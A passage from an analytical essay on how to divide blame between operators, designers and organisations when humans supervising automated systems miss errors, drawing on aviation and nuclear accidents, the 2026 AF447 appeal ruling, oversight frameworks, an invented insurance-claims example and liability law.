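But Reason was writing about how to prevent accidents, and his argument applies less readily to blame. After an accident, he says, the important issue is how and why the defences failed, "not who blundered". He also says that the decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken "but they need not be". For example, a hospital manager who sets sensible staffing levels will still leave some nights thinly covered. A latent condition therefore does not by itself show that anyone is at fault. To blame the designer, one must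 also show that they knew or should have known of the weakness and had a better arrangement available.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that blame tends to fall on the operator rather than the designers. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator protects the technological system by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, despite having had limited control over what it did.

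This can happen without anyone intending it, as Elish shows with the example of aviation law. For decades, a US regulation has made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft, while autopilots have taken over most of the flying. The certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be at fault on paper. Elish develops the idea through two accidents.

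Early on March 28, 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure, then jammed open and let cooling water drain out. Backup pumps started automatically, but a maintenance worker had left valves closed after a test two days before, and nothing in the control room showed whether those valves were open or closed.

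The control room also had no direct indicator of how much cooling water remained. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Surrounded by alarms and believing there was too much water, they switched off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission under John Kemeny found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design, but also stated that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but argues that they made wrong decisions because they had wrong information, and that other people had created the conditions for the accident. Managers had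 known for weeks that the pipe was clogging but chose not to stop the reactor, and they had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, entered ice crystals that blocked its Pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed readings, so it disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. At the same moment, the flight computers switched to Alternate Law, a mode that lacks the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up and kept trying to climb.

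The design of the cockpit made the mistake harder to correct. The pilots' control sticks gave no feedback about each other, so neither man knew that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The nose rose so high that the computer treated its own reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the probes froze, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that Pitot tubes on the A330 could ice up and was beginning to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

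Both accidents were failures of display and handover rather than missed errors in the strict sense. At Three Mile Island, the automatic system correctly ran the pumps and the operators overrode it, although they also failed to notice a jammed valve. On Flight 447, the automation disconnected with a warning, and the pilots then failed to control the aircraft. The accidents resemble missed errors because people had to step in rarely and suddenly, with a poor understanding of what the machine was doing. The analogy works well for a radiologist whose software hides the relevant image, but less well for one who looks straight at a visible tumour and does not see it.

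Elish also describes a case in which no moral crumple zone formed. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technician's display indicated that the machine had delivered no dose when it had. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technician could not have known, and because the story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to take the blame mainly in the first days after a public disaster, as in Tempe, where the police chief told a reporter soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault.

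Three accidents can illustrate a pattern but cannot show how common it is. Calling someone a "moral crumple zone" also implies that the person had little control, which is usually what is in dispute. This makes Flight 447 an awkward example. Elish writes that the pilots had sufficient information to react and should have had the knowledge and time to recover, so she has to argue that their training and the habits of automated flying had left them unable to use that information.

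### Air France and Airbus on trial

French courts spent years on that argument and reached opposite conclusions (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, an appeal chamber sent it to trial in May 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. The prosecution appealed ten days later. On May 21, 2026, after an eight-week appeal trial the previous autumn, the Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter.

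In 2023, the lower court found that Airbus and Air France had committed errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" between those errors and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The appeal depended on whether that link existed. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", as quoted in AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The appeal court called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen" and held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for it.

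One fault the Cour d'appel de Paris found concerned ECAM, the Airbus cockpit screen that reports system failures. The court held that a general message explaining the origin of the failure, shown in its first seconds, would have allowed the crew to react properly. Airbus could have added one after the first incidents involving three Pitot probes. The court treated the omission as negligence and as part of a failure to inform airlines and pilots, and held that it contributed indirectly, but with certainty, to the situation in which 228 people died. Prosecutors had also accused the companies of poor training and of not following up earlier sensor faults, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

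This is very close to the three-step argument. The court treated the pilots' actions as part of a chain that the companies had set up and could have broken. The word "solely" goes further than that reasoning does. If the pilots' actions were part of the chain, they were among the causes, and whether the pilots deserve some blame depends on what one could expect of a crew with their training. The earlier Pitot incidents support both sides. They gave Airbus its warning, but none was a crash, so other crews had evidently come through them. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, had mostly emphasized the role of the crew, who mishandled the loss of airspeed and pushed the aircraft into a stall. The pilots died in the crash and were not defendants, so the court never had to weigh a sentence for them against one for the companies.

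Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, which Insurance Journal said amounted to a few minutes of revenue. Both sides cared more about the conviction's effect on reputations than about the fine. Daniele Lamy, whose son died in the crash and who leads the victims' association, said the conviction had "rehabilitated" the pilots. The French pilots' union, SNPL, also welcomed the conviction in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

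Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the prosecutors' submissions and the judges' dismissal in 2019, as well as the prosecution's submissions and the acquittal at the first trial. Prosecutors did ask the first court to drop the charges, but at the appeal trial they demanded the maximum fine, as Insurance Journal's *Air France, Airbus Dispute Pilot Roles in Rio-Paris Crash* (2025) reported. Air France similarly complained that its criminal liability had "previously been ruled out twice", in a statement quoted in Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, and a lawyer for the families said that a further full trial was possible.

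### Rules that only add a person

Lawmakers also design workflows when they require a human to take part in an automated decision. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), argues that they often do this badly. It describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists engineers once made of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator worries that an algorithm will make a certain kind of mistake, notes that people are good at avoiding it, and adds a person. But the combination has weaknesses that neither the person nor the algorithm has alone. Bainbridge had reported the same criticism of such lists forty years earlier.

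Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say what the human in a decision process is for, and then to regulate the whole arrangement, as regulators already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They take no side on whether a given decision should involve a human. Someone who is there to correct errors needs time, information and the power to stop the process, whereas someone who is there to be accountable may need to do little more than sign off. If a rule requires "human oversight" without choosing between these purposes, a person who was only set up to sign off can later be judged on whether they caught the errors.

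In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews the results. Green would move the burden from that official to the institution that adopts the algorithm.

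The claim about legitimacy is plausible, but it depends on what would happen without the rule. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, a reviewer who catches even a fifth of its errors is an improvement. The rule does harm when it leads an agency or a court to accept a system it would otherwise have rejected.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026) describes a failure that more than one person missed. During the war with Iran that spring, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst with special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot had made up the answer.

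The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, summarising the CNN story, reports that the analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to format the report, and sent it up the chain of command. The report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and armed teams were preparing to board when officials looked more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and called off the operation. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as saying this happened "only just before the planned operation".

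The analyst was the first reviewer and the obvious person to blame. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from, and that AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources. The commanders who reviewed the report next are harder to blame, because nothing in its format showed them that a chatbot had produced its central claim. Whoever lets AI-written and analyst-written intelligence circulate in the same form removes the information that would prompt a second look. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before and that the services have no standard joint guidelines for catching them, which is the kind of latent condition Reason had in mind.

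The episode also shows that people could catch the error, since officials found it in time once they had a strong reason to examine the report. The account rests on four anonymous sources, and Keating notes that it leaves unclear exactly how the analyst used the AI and how the officials discovered the mistake, so it is hard to say whether a sensible procedure or luck stopped the boarding.

### Hindsight and available alternatives

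After an accident, the designer's mistake looks as obvious as the operator's. Anyone can now see that the cockpit of Flight 447 needed a clearer message, but before the crash that message was one of many possible improvements to a very safe aircraft. James Reason says that managers can identify latent conditions in advance, but a large organisation has hundreds of them, and most never hurt anybody.

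A fair test is whether the designers had a specific warning and how they responded to it. The managers at Three Mile Island do badly on this test because the pipe had been clogging for weeks. Airbus had a warning from earlier Pitot incidents. It was replacing the probes, which counts in its favour, but the appeal court thought it should have told pilots more in the meantime. Elish reports that by 2016 Google had turned away from cars that need a person to take over in difficult moments because it saw no reasonable way to solve the handover problem. Its competitors could at least have known that the problem was serious.

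The third step of the argument has a deeper difficulty because every workflow, even the best possible one, has a predictable rate of misses. Elish agrees that automation has made flying significantly safer. A designer who accepts a few predictable misses because every alternative would kill more people has created a predictable failure but done nothing wrong. The principle should therefore apply only when a better arrangement was available, with drawbacks a reasonable person would have accepted. This is the ordinary standard of negligence, applied to the designer. Anyone blaming the designer then has to name the better arrangement, as the French court did with the ECAM message.

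The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems nobody could prevent every accident. He called Three Mile Island a "normal accident" because such a complex and tightly connected plant was bound to have one sooner or later. If he was right, it makes little sense to blame designers for failing to prevent a particular sequence of events. But one can still blame whoever decided to build the plant, on Bainbridge's principle that some processes should not exist if nobody can make their failures tolerable.

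### When "the system did it" is an excuse

Operators can abuse this argument. Almost any lapse has some background of time pressure or poor tools that a careless person can point to. Reason concedes that some unsafe acts are egregious, and says the operators at Chernobyl "wrongly violated plant procedures". He wants organisations to agree on where blameless conduct ends. He reports that assessors in aviation maintenance judged about 90 percent of quality lapses to be blameless. That figure comes from one field, where people work with their hands rather than supervise a machine, and it still leaves about one lapse in ten that was not judged blameless.

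If misses are predictable across operators, one way to tell operator fault from design fault is to ask whether most competent people in the same position would have caught the error. The lawyers who filed invented citations without looking them up clearly fail this test. The test is harder to apply when nobody knows how other people would have done, as is usual after a rare event.

The US missile strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Critics first suspected AI, but Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, which leaves open which humans were responsible. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system, and that the military hit 1,000 targets that day. According to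 The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's work on AI, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field for two decades, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Whoever checked the Minab target may have been careless, but the people who let the profession shrink and then set a pace of 1,000 targets in a day made careless checking much more likely.

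### Many designers

"The designer" is usually many people. Elish's list for Three Mile Island includes the people who laid out the control room, the managers who put off repairs and the regulators who ignored problems. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this "the problem of many hands" and uses the Therac-25 as an example, since everyone from programmers to executives had a part in it. Each of them can say, often truthfully, that their contribution was small and would have been harmless without the others. An operator can't make that defence, which is one reason people blame operators so readily.

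Defenders of the position reply that a company can be at fault even if no single employee is, because it decides how its departments pass on warnings and can make one person responsible for the whole workflow. The French appeal court applied this reasoning when it convicted two companies but no engineers or managers. However, Airbus and Air France clashed over the pilots' role at the trial, and the conviction took seventeen years, followed an acquittal, required a judgment of more than 400 pages and may not stand. Prosecutors could also identify a specific omission. If a hospital, a software vendor and a regulator each make a defensible decision, and the misses result only from the combination, the argument from fault may not identify anyone to blame.

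## The case for dividing blame by how much control each party had

An operator can be careless in a workflow that was also badly designed. In Tempe the safety driver was looking down, and Uber had removed the second employee and had not been watching the camera footage. People who hold the third position judge each party separately by what it knew, what it could have done and how far it fell short. The answers differ from case to case, so they reach no general verdict on safety drivers or radiologists.

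### Blame is not a fixed sum

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that how responsible someone is for a harm depends on that person, the harm and the connection between them. On this view, blaming the company more does not mean blaming the operator less. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is as responsible as a lone gunman would have been.

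Blame for a missed error is less clear-cut because several things usually had to go wrong together. If two gunmen shot a man and it took both bullets to kill him, Zimmerman would still hold each gunman fully responsible, but other philosophers would say that each did only part of the killing and is somewhat less responsible. Even on that view, a second bullet from a gun that fell off a shelf and went off would reduce the first gunman's responsibility just as much as a bullet from another guilty person. An operator may therefore deserve less blame because the screen hid the error, but not merely because a manager is also to blame.

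Vasquez's defence pointed to the absence of a second employee in the car. On this view, Uber's decision not to have one reduces her blame only to the extent that it made watching the road harder for her, but it counts against Uber either way.

Compensation differs from blame because a victim's loss is a specific amount, and courts that divide it by percentages of fault need those percentages to add up to 100. Even so, the law does not always treat responsibility as a fixed total to be divided. *Responsibility and blame*, by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, cites a standard legal principle that one defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

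### What an operator needs in order to be in control

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the two usual conditions for blame, power over the outcome and knowledge of the situation. For people who supervise AI systems, they add a third condition, self-control, which is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. A supervisor who meets all three is morally responsible for the oversight. To be effective, the supervisor also needs "fitting intentions", which means wanting to do the job properly.

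Separating responsibility from effectiveness helps to locate blame. A reviewer who misses an error is ineffective, but is responsible if they could have caught it and didn't care to, and not if they lacked the knowledge or the power. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a system for filing objections that nobody reads, as real options. They also say that an operator lacks self-control if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A lapse that looks like the operator's fault can therefore come from the design of the workflow.

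Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar at the Universidad Central del Este, asks when a person who signs an AI-assisted decision should be liable for it under Spanish and French law. She proposes four material conditions of control, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026): access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. If the operator lacked control, she does not shift liability to the company that made or used the system without first finding out who controlled the conditions that mattered.

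A third list, in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It is meant for people who design oversight, not people who assign blame. To monitor a system, operators must have the right information, notice the relevant signs in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances.

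| What the operator needs | Silva Urdaneta | Gaube and colleagues | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Access to relevant information | Information availability | Epistemic access (sufficient knowledge) |
| Understanding | Functional understanding | Detecting and interpreting the signs | Epistemic access |
| Freedom to disagree | Real possibility of contradiction | Feasibility, including the cost of intervening | No separate condition |
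| Power to act | Effective power to intervene | Capability and feasibility | Causal power |
| State of mind | No separate condition | Willingness, as part of capability | Self-control and fitting intentions |

On all three lists, a signature or an override button is not enough without information and real power to act. The Social Science Research Council reached similar conclusions from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where effective oversight of AI agents required knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. But the agreement is less independent than it looks, because Gaube and colleagues built on the work of Sterz and colleagues, and the two groups share members.

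Silva Urdaneta's most useful addition is that an operator's circumstances can contradict each other. An operator may see an error and have a working override button, but work somewhere that punishes disagreement. Sterz and colleagues add the operator's state of mind, which is needed to distinguish an exhausted reviewer from an indifferent one. Gaube and colleagues divide knowledge into stages, which helps to show where it failed. If the crucial fact was missing from the screen or buried on it, the fault probably lies in the design. If the operator saw the fact and misread it, one has to look at the operator's training and care.

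Gaube and colleagues also note that several people may oversee the same system. For example, a radiologist may correct one report while a safety officer looks for patterns across hundreds. When they applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers, they found a risk of diffused responsibility. Baum and colleagues describe a philosophical standard, meaningful human control, that also covers people other than the operator. It requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating a system understands what it can do and is suitably placed to be morally responsible for it.

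### The substitution test

Safety investigators have a formal test of whether most competent people would have caught the error. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, credits this "substitution test" to Neil Johnston. They imagine replacing the person with someone from the same field who has comparable qualifications and experience, then ask whether the replacement would have acted differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", Johnston thinks blame only obscures the system's deficiencies.

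James Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made a similar mistake. This version of the test is much more lenient, because a reviewer who would catch a given error nine times out of ten still could not be sure of catching it. It is better to ask whether the peers would probably have caught the error.

Reason applies the test only after dealing with drugs, alcohol and deliberate rule-breaking. The Tempe case would not reach the test if Vasquez knowingly broke the phone rule. An internal guide at Vietnam Airlines includes an earlier "foresight test", which people fail if they knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making an error more likely. A safety driver who chose to stay up all night before a shift would fail it.

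The substitution test distinguishes a lapse peculiar to one person from one that almost anyone would have made in the same situation. If almost anyone would have missed the error, the operator is not to blame for missing it. This does not prove that the designer is to blame, because the designer may have had no better workflow available.

Failing the test does not prove that the operator is to blame either. Reason's example is the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. A properly trained technician would have done the work differently, but this one was largely self-taught, and nobody had supervised him adequately. Reason considers such errors largely blameless. EPUT, a mental health trust in England's National Health Service, makes the same exception in its version of the test. Its investigators compare staff with their peers, but they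 also ask whether the person missed training that the peers received and whether senior colleagues failed to supervise them.

Much therefore depends on whom we compare the operator with. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe the response to the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. The alarm worked, but the message on the screen did not say exactly where the fire was. The employee on duty was on his third day and working alone. He sent a guard, who searched the attic of the wrong building. The employee then phoned his manager instead of the fire brigade, and more than half an hour passed before anyone called the brigade. An experienced employee might well have done better, but another newcomer probably would not. Comparing him with another newcomer excuses him and directs attention to whoever left him to handle the alarm alone.

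The test is weakest when a whole profession has grown careless, because it compares people with their peers. If most lawyers stopped looking up citations, a lawyer who filed invented ones would pass the test. Reason himself notes that routine shortcuts can become so automatic that people take them without deciding to break the rules.

Standards can also fall without anyone being lazy. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may become worse at noticing strategic omissions. Other lawyers with the same experience would miss them too, so each would pass a test based on what their peers would catch, while their clients got worse contracts.

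One can repair the test by imagining a person with the skills and habits the job requires, instead of a typical member of the profession. Someone then has to decide what the job requires, which the original test seemed to make unnecessary. The stricter version is fair for easy, well-known precautions, such as looking up a case. It is unfair to blame individuals for lacking a skill their work no longer lets them practise, but one can blame whoever arranged the work that way and still relied on the skill.

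### A claims reviewer with 40 seconds per file

An invented example shows how the conditions and the test work together. A health insurer's software reads each claim and recommends paying or refusing it, and a reviewer must approve or override each recommendation. He has 40 seconds per file, sees only the software's summary, and gets a lower performance rating each time he overrides it. The software misreads a date in a hospital letter, concludes that a patient's illness began before the policy did, and recommends refusing to pay for an operation. The summary repeats the wrong date, and the reviewer approves the refusal. The patient suffers lasting damage while waiting for surgery.

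The reviewer lacked the correct date, which appeared only in the letter. He may have known that the software sometimes misreads dates, but he had no way of telling when. He could override it only by guessing, and he would lose marks for each guess. Any comparable reviewer would probably have approved the refusal too. He is not to blame for the miss, though he may deserve some blame for not reporting the problem with the workflow if he understood the danger and could have done so safely.

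The insurer chose all three features of the workflow and could have changed any of them. Silva Urdaneta would still require proof of causation, since poor oversight does not establish liability by itself. Causation is easy to prove here because a reviewer who saw the letter would have had a good chance of catching the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement in the 2023 SCHUFA case, where the EU's Court of Justice held that a lender's heavy reliance on an agency's credit score amounted to a solely automated decision. A person was involved but considered no other relevant data.

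Suppose the reviewer can open the whole file, but nothing else changes. If the letter is on page 31 of 60, he has no realistic chance of finding it in 40 seconds. His peers would miss it too, so our judgment of him should barely change. If the letter appears beside the summary with the date highlighted, most reviewers would notice the conflict, so he deserves some blame for missing it. Such time limits are plausible. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

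If the reviewer has unlimited time but still sees only the summary, he is no more to blame than before, because nothing in the summary shows that the date is wrong. Time and information together help much more than either does alone. With both, a competent reviewer would probably find the letter, and one who never opened it would be substantially to blame. The insurer would then deserve less blame than before, but only because it had corrected two of the three faults in its workflow.

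In another version of the original workflow, the summary warns that the date conflicts with another document, but the reviewer approves the refusal anyway. He had a specific reason to doubt the recommendation, and 40 seconds is enough time to press a button. If such warnings are rare and usually right, most reviewers would have stopped, and he is clearly to blame. The insurer deserves some credit for the warning, but it still hides the file and penalises anyone who acts on the warning, so his blame rises sharply without a matching fall in the insurer's. If the warning appears on every third file and is nearly always false, other reviewers would also have learned to ignore it, and most of the blame returns to the insurer.

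The penalty for overrides is the hardest feature to weigh, because it leaves the reviewer's formal power intact but gives him a reason not to use it. Sterz and colleagues note that even having to file a report after each override may discourage people from overriding. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. A lost mark does not excuse a reviewer who approves a refusal he has good reason to think wrong. It is a better excuse when he has only a faint doubt, and the threat of dismissal would be a stronger excuse still.

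### Measuring control

Control comes in degrees, and usually nobody has measured it. Sterz and colleagues accept that oversight can be more or less effective and leave open how effective it must be. *Don't blame me* suggests that operators need more knowledge and influence if they are there to prevent harm than if they are there mainly to improve performance.

One formula, proposed by Chockler and Halpern, sets an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before the outcome depended on that act. When a motion passes by five votes to four, the outcome already depends on each winning vote, so N is 0 and each of the five voters scores 1. When it passes by nine to none, four other people would have had to switch before the outcome depended on any one vote, so each voter scores 1/5.

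The formula is not much help with the claims reviewer. The wrongful refusal required both the software's mistake and his approval, so both score 1. Halpern's later *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) shows that scores also depend on which alternatives one counts as allowable. Someone has to decide whether to count the possibility of the reviewer overriding a plausible recommendation when he could have known of no reason to do so.

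*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint cost. Each member's share of a group's blame is the average amount that member adds, over every order in which the group could be assembled. Suppose a better workflow from the insurer would alone have cut the chance of the wrongful refusal by 60 percentage points, a more careful reviewer alone by 10, and both together by 80. The reviewer adds 10 points if counted first and 20 if counted second, for an average of 15. The insurer adds 60 or 70, for an average of 65. The two shares add up to 80, so the method treats blame as a fixed total to be divided, contrary to Zimmerman. In most real cases, the three starting numbers would be guesses.

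Better data would not remove the problem. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) considers patients who smoked, were exposed to asbestos and developed cancer. When the two causes worked together, the researchers have to assume a rule for dividing responsibility between them. One alternative rule assigns a larger share to the patient's own vulnerability.

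Defenders can reply that only dividing money requires exact numbers. Assigning blame often requires knowing only that someone had a great deal of control or almost none, as in the original claims case. An investigator could also run the substitution test as an experiment by giving the same file to 20 comparable reviewers under the same conditions and counting how many approve it.

### Who holds the evidence and sets the shares

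That experiment needs the insurer's cooperation. The designer usually has the records of what the screen showed, how often reviewers overrode the software, and which errors had come to light before, so a reviewer who says that everyone approved such files may be unable to prove it. Silva Urdaneta treats traceability separately from her four conditions because a log gives the operator no control, though without one it may be impossible to show who had it.

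Keeping logs does not always solve the problem. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the more often a person and an AI system exchange questions and answers, the more influence the person has, but the harder it becomes to tell whose contribution led to a failure. For example, the record clearly shows that a reviewer had little control if they only approved or rejected a recommendation, but it is far harder to interpret when a lawyer, who has much more control, spends a day revising a brief with a chatbot.

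One remedy is to presume that the operator lacked control unless the designer can show otherwise. This would put the burden of proof on the party best able to meet it and give companies a reason to keep good records. It would also excuse some careless operators when logs are missing, so it suits disputes about compensation better than decisions about whether an individual did wrong.

A powerful party can also make an operator appear to have more control than he does. The insurer could write into the reviewer's contract that the final decision is his, then point to the override button. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warns that adding a human should not serve to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. The lists of conditions give the operator some protection because they concern what he could see and do, not just what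 his contract says. They protect him less if the insurer also chooses the investigator and defines what counts as adequate time.

Payment raises the same danger. Once blame is divided into percentages, someone must decide what happens to the share of a party that is bankrupt or immune. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), modern American tort law much more often divides the missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their own shares than splits it equally. An insurer with good lawyers can contest every percentage, while the patient waits for the money and the reviewer pays for a defence.

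## The case for making the organisation pay regardless of who was at fault

People who hold the fourth position would settle compensation separately from blame, to avoid disputes over percentages of fault. The organisation that runs the automated activity and profits from it would pay for the harm. If the operator may have been careless, the organisation would deal with that internally or not at all.

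Making the organisation pay regardless of fault is most attractive when nobody was at fault. Suppose a radiologist carefully reads a scan that software has marked clear, and misses a tumour that most of her colleagues would also have missed. She is not at fault, and neither is the hospital if it had no better workflow available. If the patient can claim only from someone at fault, the patient gets nothing, even though the hospital has saved money by using the software on thousands of other scans.

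### Four ways to arrange payment

Lawyers distinguish several rules under which someone can owe money without being to blame, and they treat this patient differently:

- Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The employer need not be at fault, but the employee must be, so an honest miss gives the patient no claim.
- Under *strict liability*, a person or company pays for certain kinds of harm without proof of carelessness. The patient must still show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm.
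- *Enterprise liability*, as this position understands it, is strict liability for whoever runs an activity. The hospital pays because some misses are a cost of reading scans this way, and nobody has to judge the radiologist.
- Under *no-fault compensation*, a fund pays anyone whose injury qualifies, and there is no defendant. New Zealand has run such a scheme for accidental injuries since 1974. The hospital contributes through a levy or taxes, so it has little financial reason to prevent misses unless its contribution rises with its accident record.

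Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, explains that a German employer is liable for harm caused by an assistant only if the employer was itself at fault, although the law presumes that it was. French employers face a stricter rule. She adds that victims have practical reasons to prefer a claim against the enterprise, because it is usually easier to identify than the individual who worked with the AI and usually has more money.

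### When nobody meets the conditions for blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn can leave nobody to blame. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control, and neither the maker nor the user can fully predict or control what such a machine will do. He concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes the gap as growing, because people have less direct control as the technology becomes more complex.

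The responsibility gap is probably narrower for supervised machines than Matthias suggests. A hospital cannot predict which scan its software will misread, but it can measure how often misreadings happen and arrange the work accordingly. If it fails to do this, somebody is to blame. The gap remains when everyone took reasonable care and the error still got through.

In the problem of many hands, many people had some control over the outcome but none had much. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who described the problem among government officials in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), thinks investigators give up too early on holding individuals responsible. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excused one person it would excuse everyone, and nobody would be responsible. But he concedes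 that even after investigators have blamed each person as far as is fair, the harm can exceed the sum of the individual faults.

Enterprise liability avoids both problems because it depends only on whether the activity caused the harm and which organisation was running it. The patient need not show what a programmer could have foreseen or which of six managers should have spoken up. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), the legal scholar David Vladeck goes further and argues that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses from advanced AI. However, the rule closes only the gap in compensation, because a hospital's payment does not make anyone blameworthy.

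The problem of many hands can also recur among organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes responsibility as spread across model developers, application builders, the organisations that deploy the systems, and users. A patient may not know which of them to sue, and the contracts between them do not help her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

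One solution is to choose the defendant in advance. Bertolini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, proposed making the party best able to control and manage a risk strictly liable for it, as a "single entry point" for lawsuits. A second study with the same title, Bertolini (2025), recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single "operator" responsible. Here "operator" means the party answerable for the system, not an employee who watches it. The chosen party can then try to recover its money from the others without delaying the patient's compensation.

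### Keeping fault but asking more of organisations

Some lawyers would rather spell out what organisations must do than make them pay regardless of fault. Mayrhofer, for example, writes about fault-based liability, under which an enterprise must carefully select, instruct and supervise the people who work for it and, in principle, its AI systems. It must also coordinate them, so a hospital that hires a good radiologist and buys good software can still be at fault for how it combines the two.

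Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires an enterprise to take precautions that are both "possible" and "reasonable", and Mayrhofer uses these two requirements to make research relevant in court. A measure is possible if experts know of a workable solution. The enterprise could have people write down their own assessment before they see the machine's, because physicians seem to resist wrong advice more often when they have already formed a view. It could also supply advice from a second AI system, train people to re-examine both the machine's reasoning and their own, or tell them how well the system performs. It generally could not rely on deception, such as presenting the machine's advice as a colleague's, even if that led to better decisions.

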